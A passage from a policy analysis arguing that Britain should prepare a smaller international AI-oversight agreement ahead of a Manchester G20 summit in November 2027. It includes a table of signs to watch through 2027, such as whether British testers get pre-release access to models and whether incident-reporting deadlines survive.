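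The best plan is probably to prepare the smaller agreement first and then offer it to everyone in Manchester. Britain could work on a text with willing governments in early 2027, invite American and Chinese officials to comment, and announce that the group will adopt it in November whoever else signs. Washington would then have a reason to negotiate, because refusing would no longer stop the agreement. Brazil, India and other G20 members that do not depend on American protection should be in the drafting group from the start, so they can resist late concessions, as African governments did in the landmine talks.

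This plan only works if Britain is prepared to carry it out. If Washington believes that Burnham will never adopt a text without American agreement, the G20's consensus rule gives it a veto over everything he proposes. His outline makes agreement a little easier because it does not include the new international body that American officials have said they will oppose.

### Signs to watch in 2027

Whether anyone has to behave differently after Manchester is a more useful test than who signs. Signatures will attract most of the attention, but New Delhi showed how little they can mean. The signs below are listed roughly in the order they could appear.

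| When | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Miami summit, December 2026 | Leaders agree to discuss the British standards | Leaders endorse the American call for no new oversight |
| Early 2027 | Britain introduces a law giving its testers access to models | Britain is still waiting for international principles |
| Each major American release | British testers see the model before the public does | Another model appears without them |
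| Mid-2027 | A draft sets deadlines for reporting incidents and covers models in internal use | The draft says "where appropriate" |
| Before the Manchester summit | A developer delays or changes a model because of an outside test | Testers only confirm what developers have already decided |
| Manchester, November 2027 | Washington accepts a duty that some American developer does not yet meet | Washington signs a list of things its companies already do |

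The mid-2027 draft is probably the most useful of these signs, because Britain would still have time to act on it. If Washington is asking by then to replace deadlines with voluntary wording, Britain should assume that the United States will not sign a strong text and put its effort into the smaller group. A request to move the whole subject to the dialogue with China would suggest the same.

A serious incident during 2027 would make the results of allied diplomacy much harder to judge. The United States might then accept within weeks what it had refused for two years, and British ministers would be tempted to claim credit. The fair test would be whether the United States adopted a text that the allies had already written. If American officials took the British standards on incident reporting because they were ready to use, the allies would have shaped the American response, even though the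 incident prompted it.
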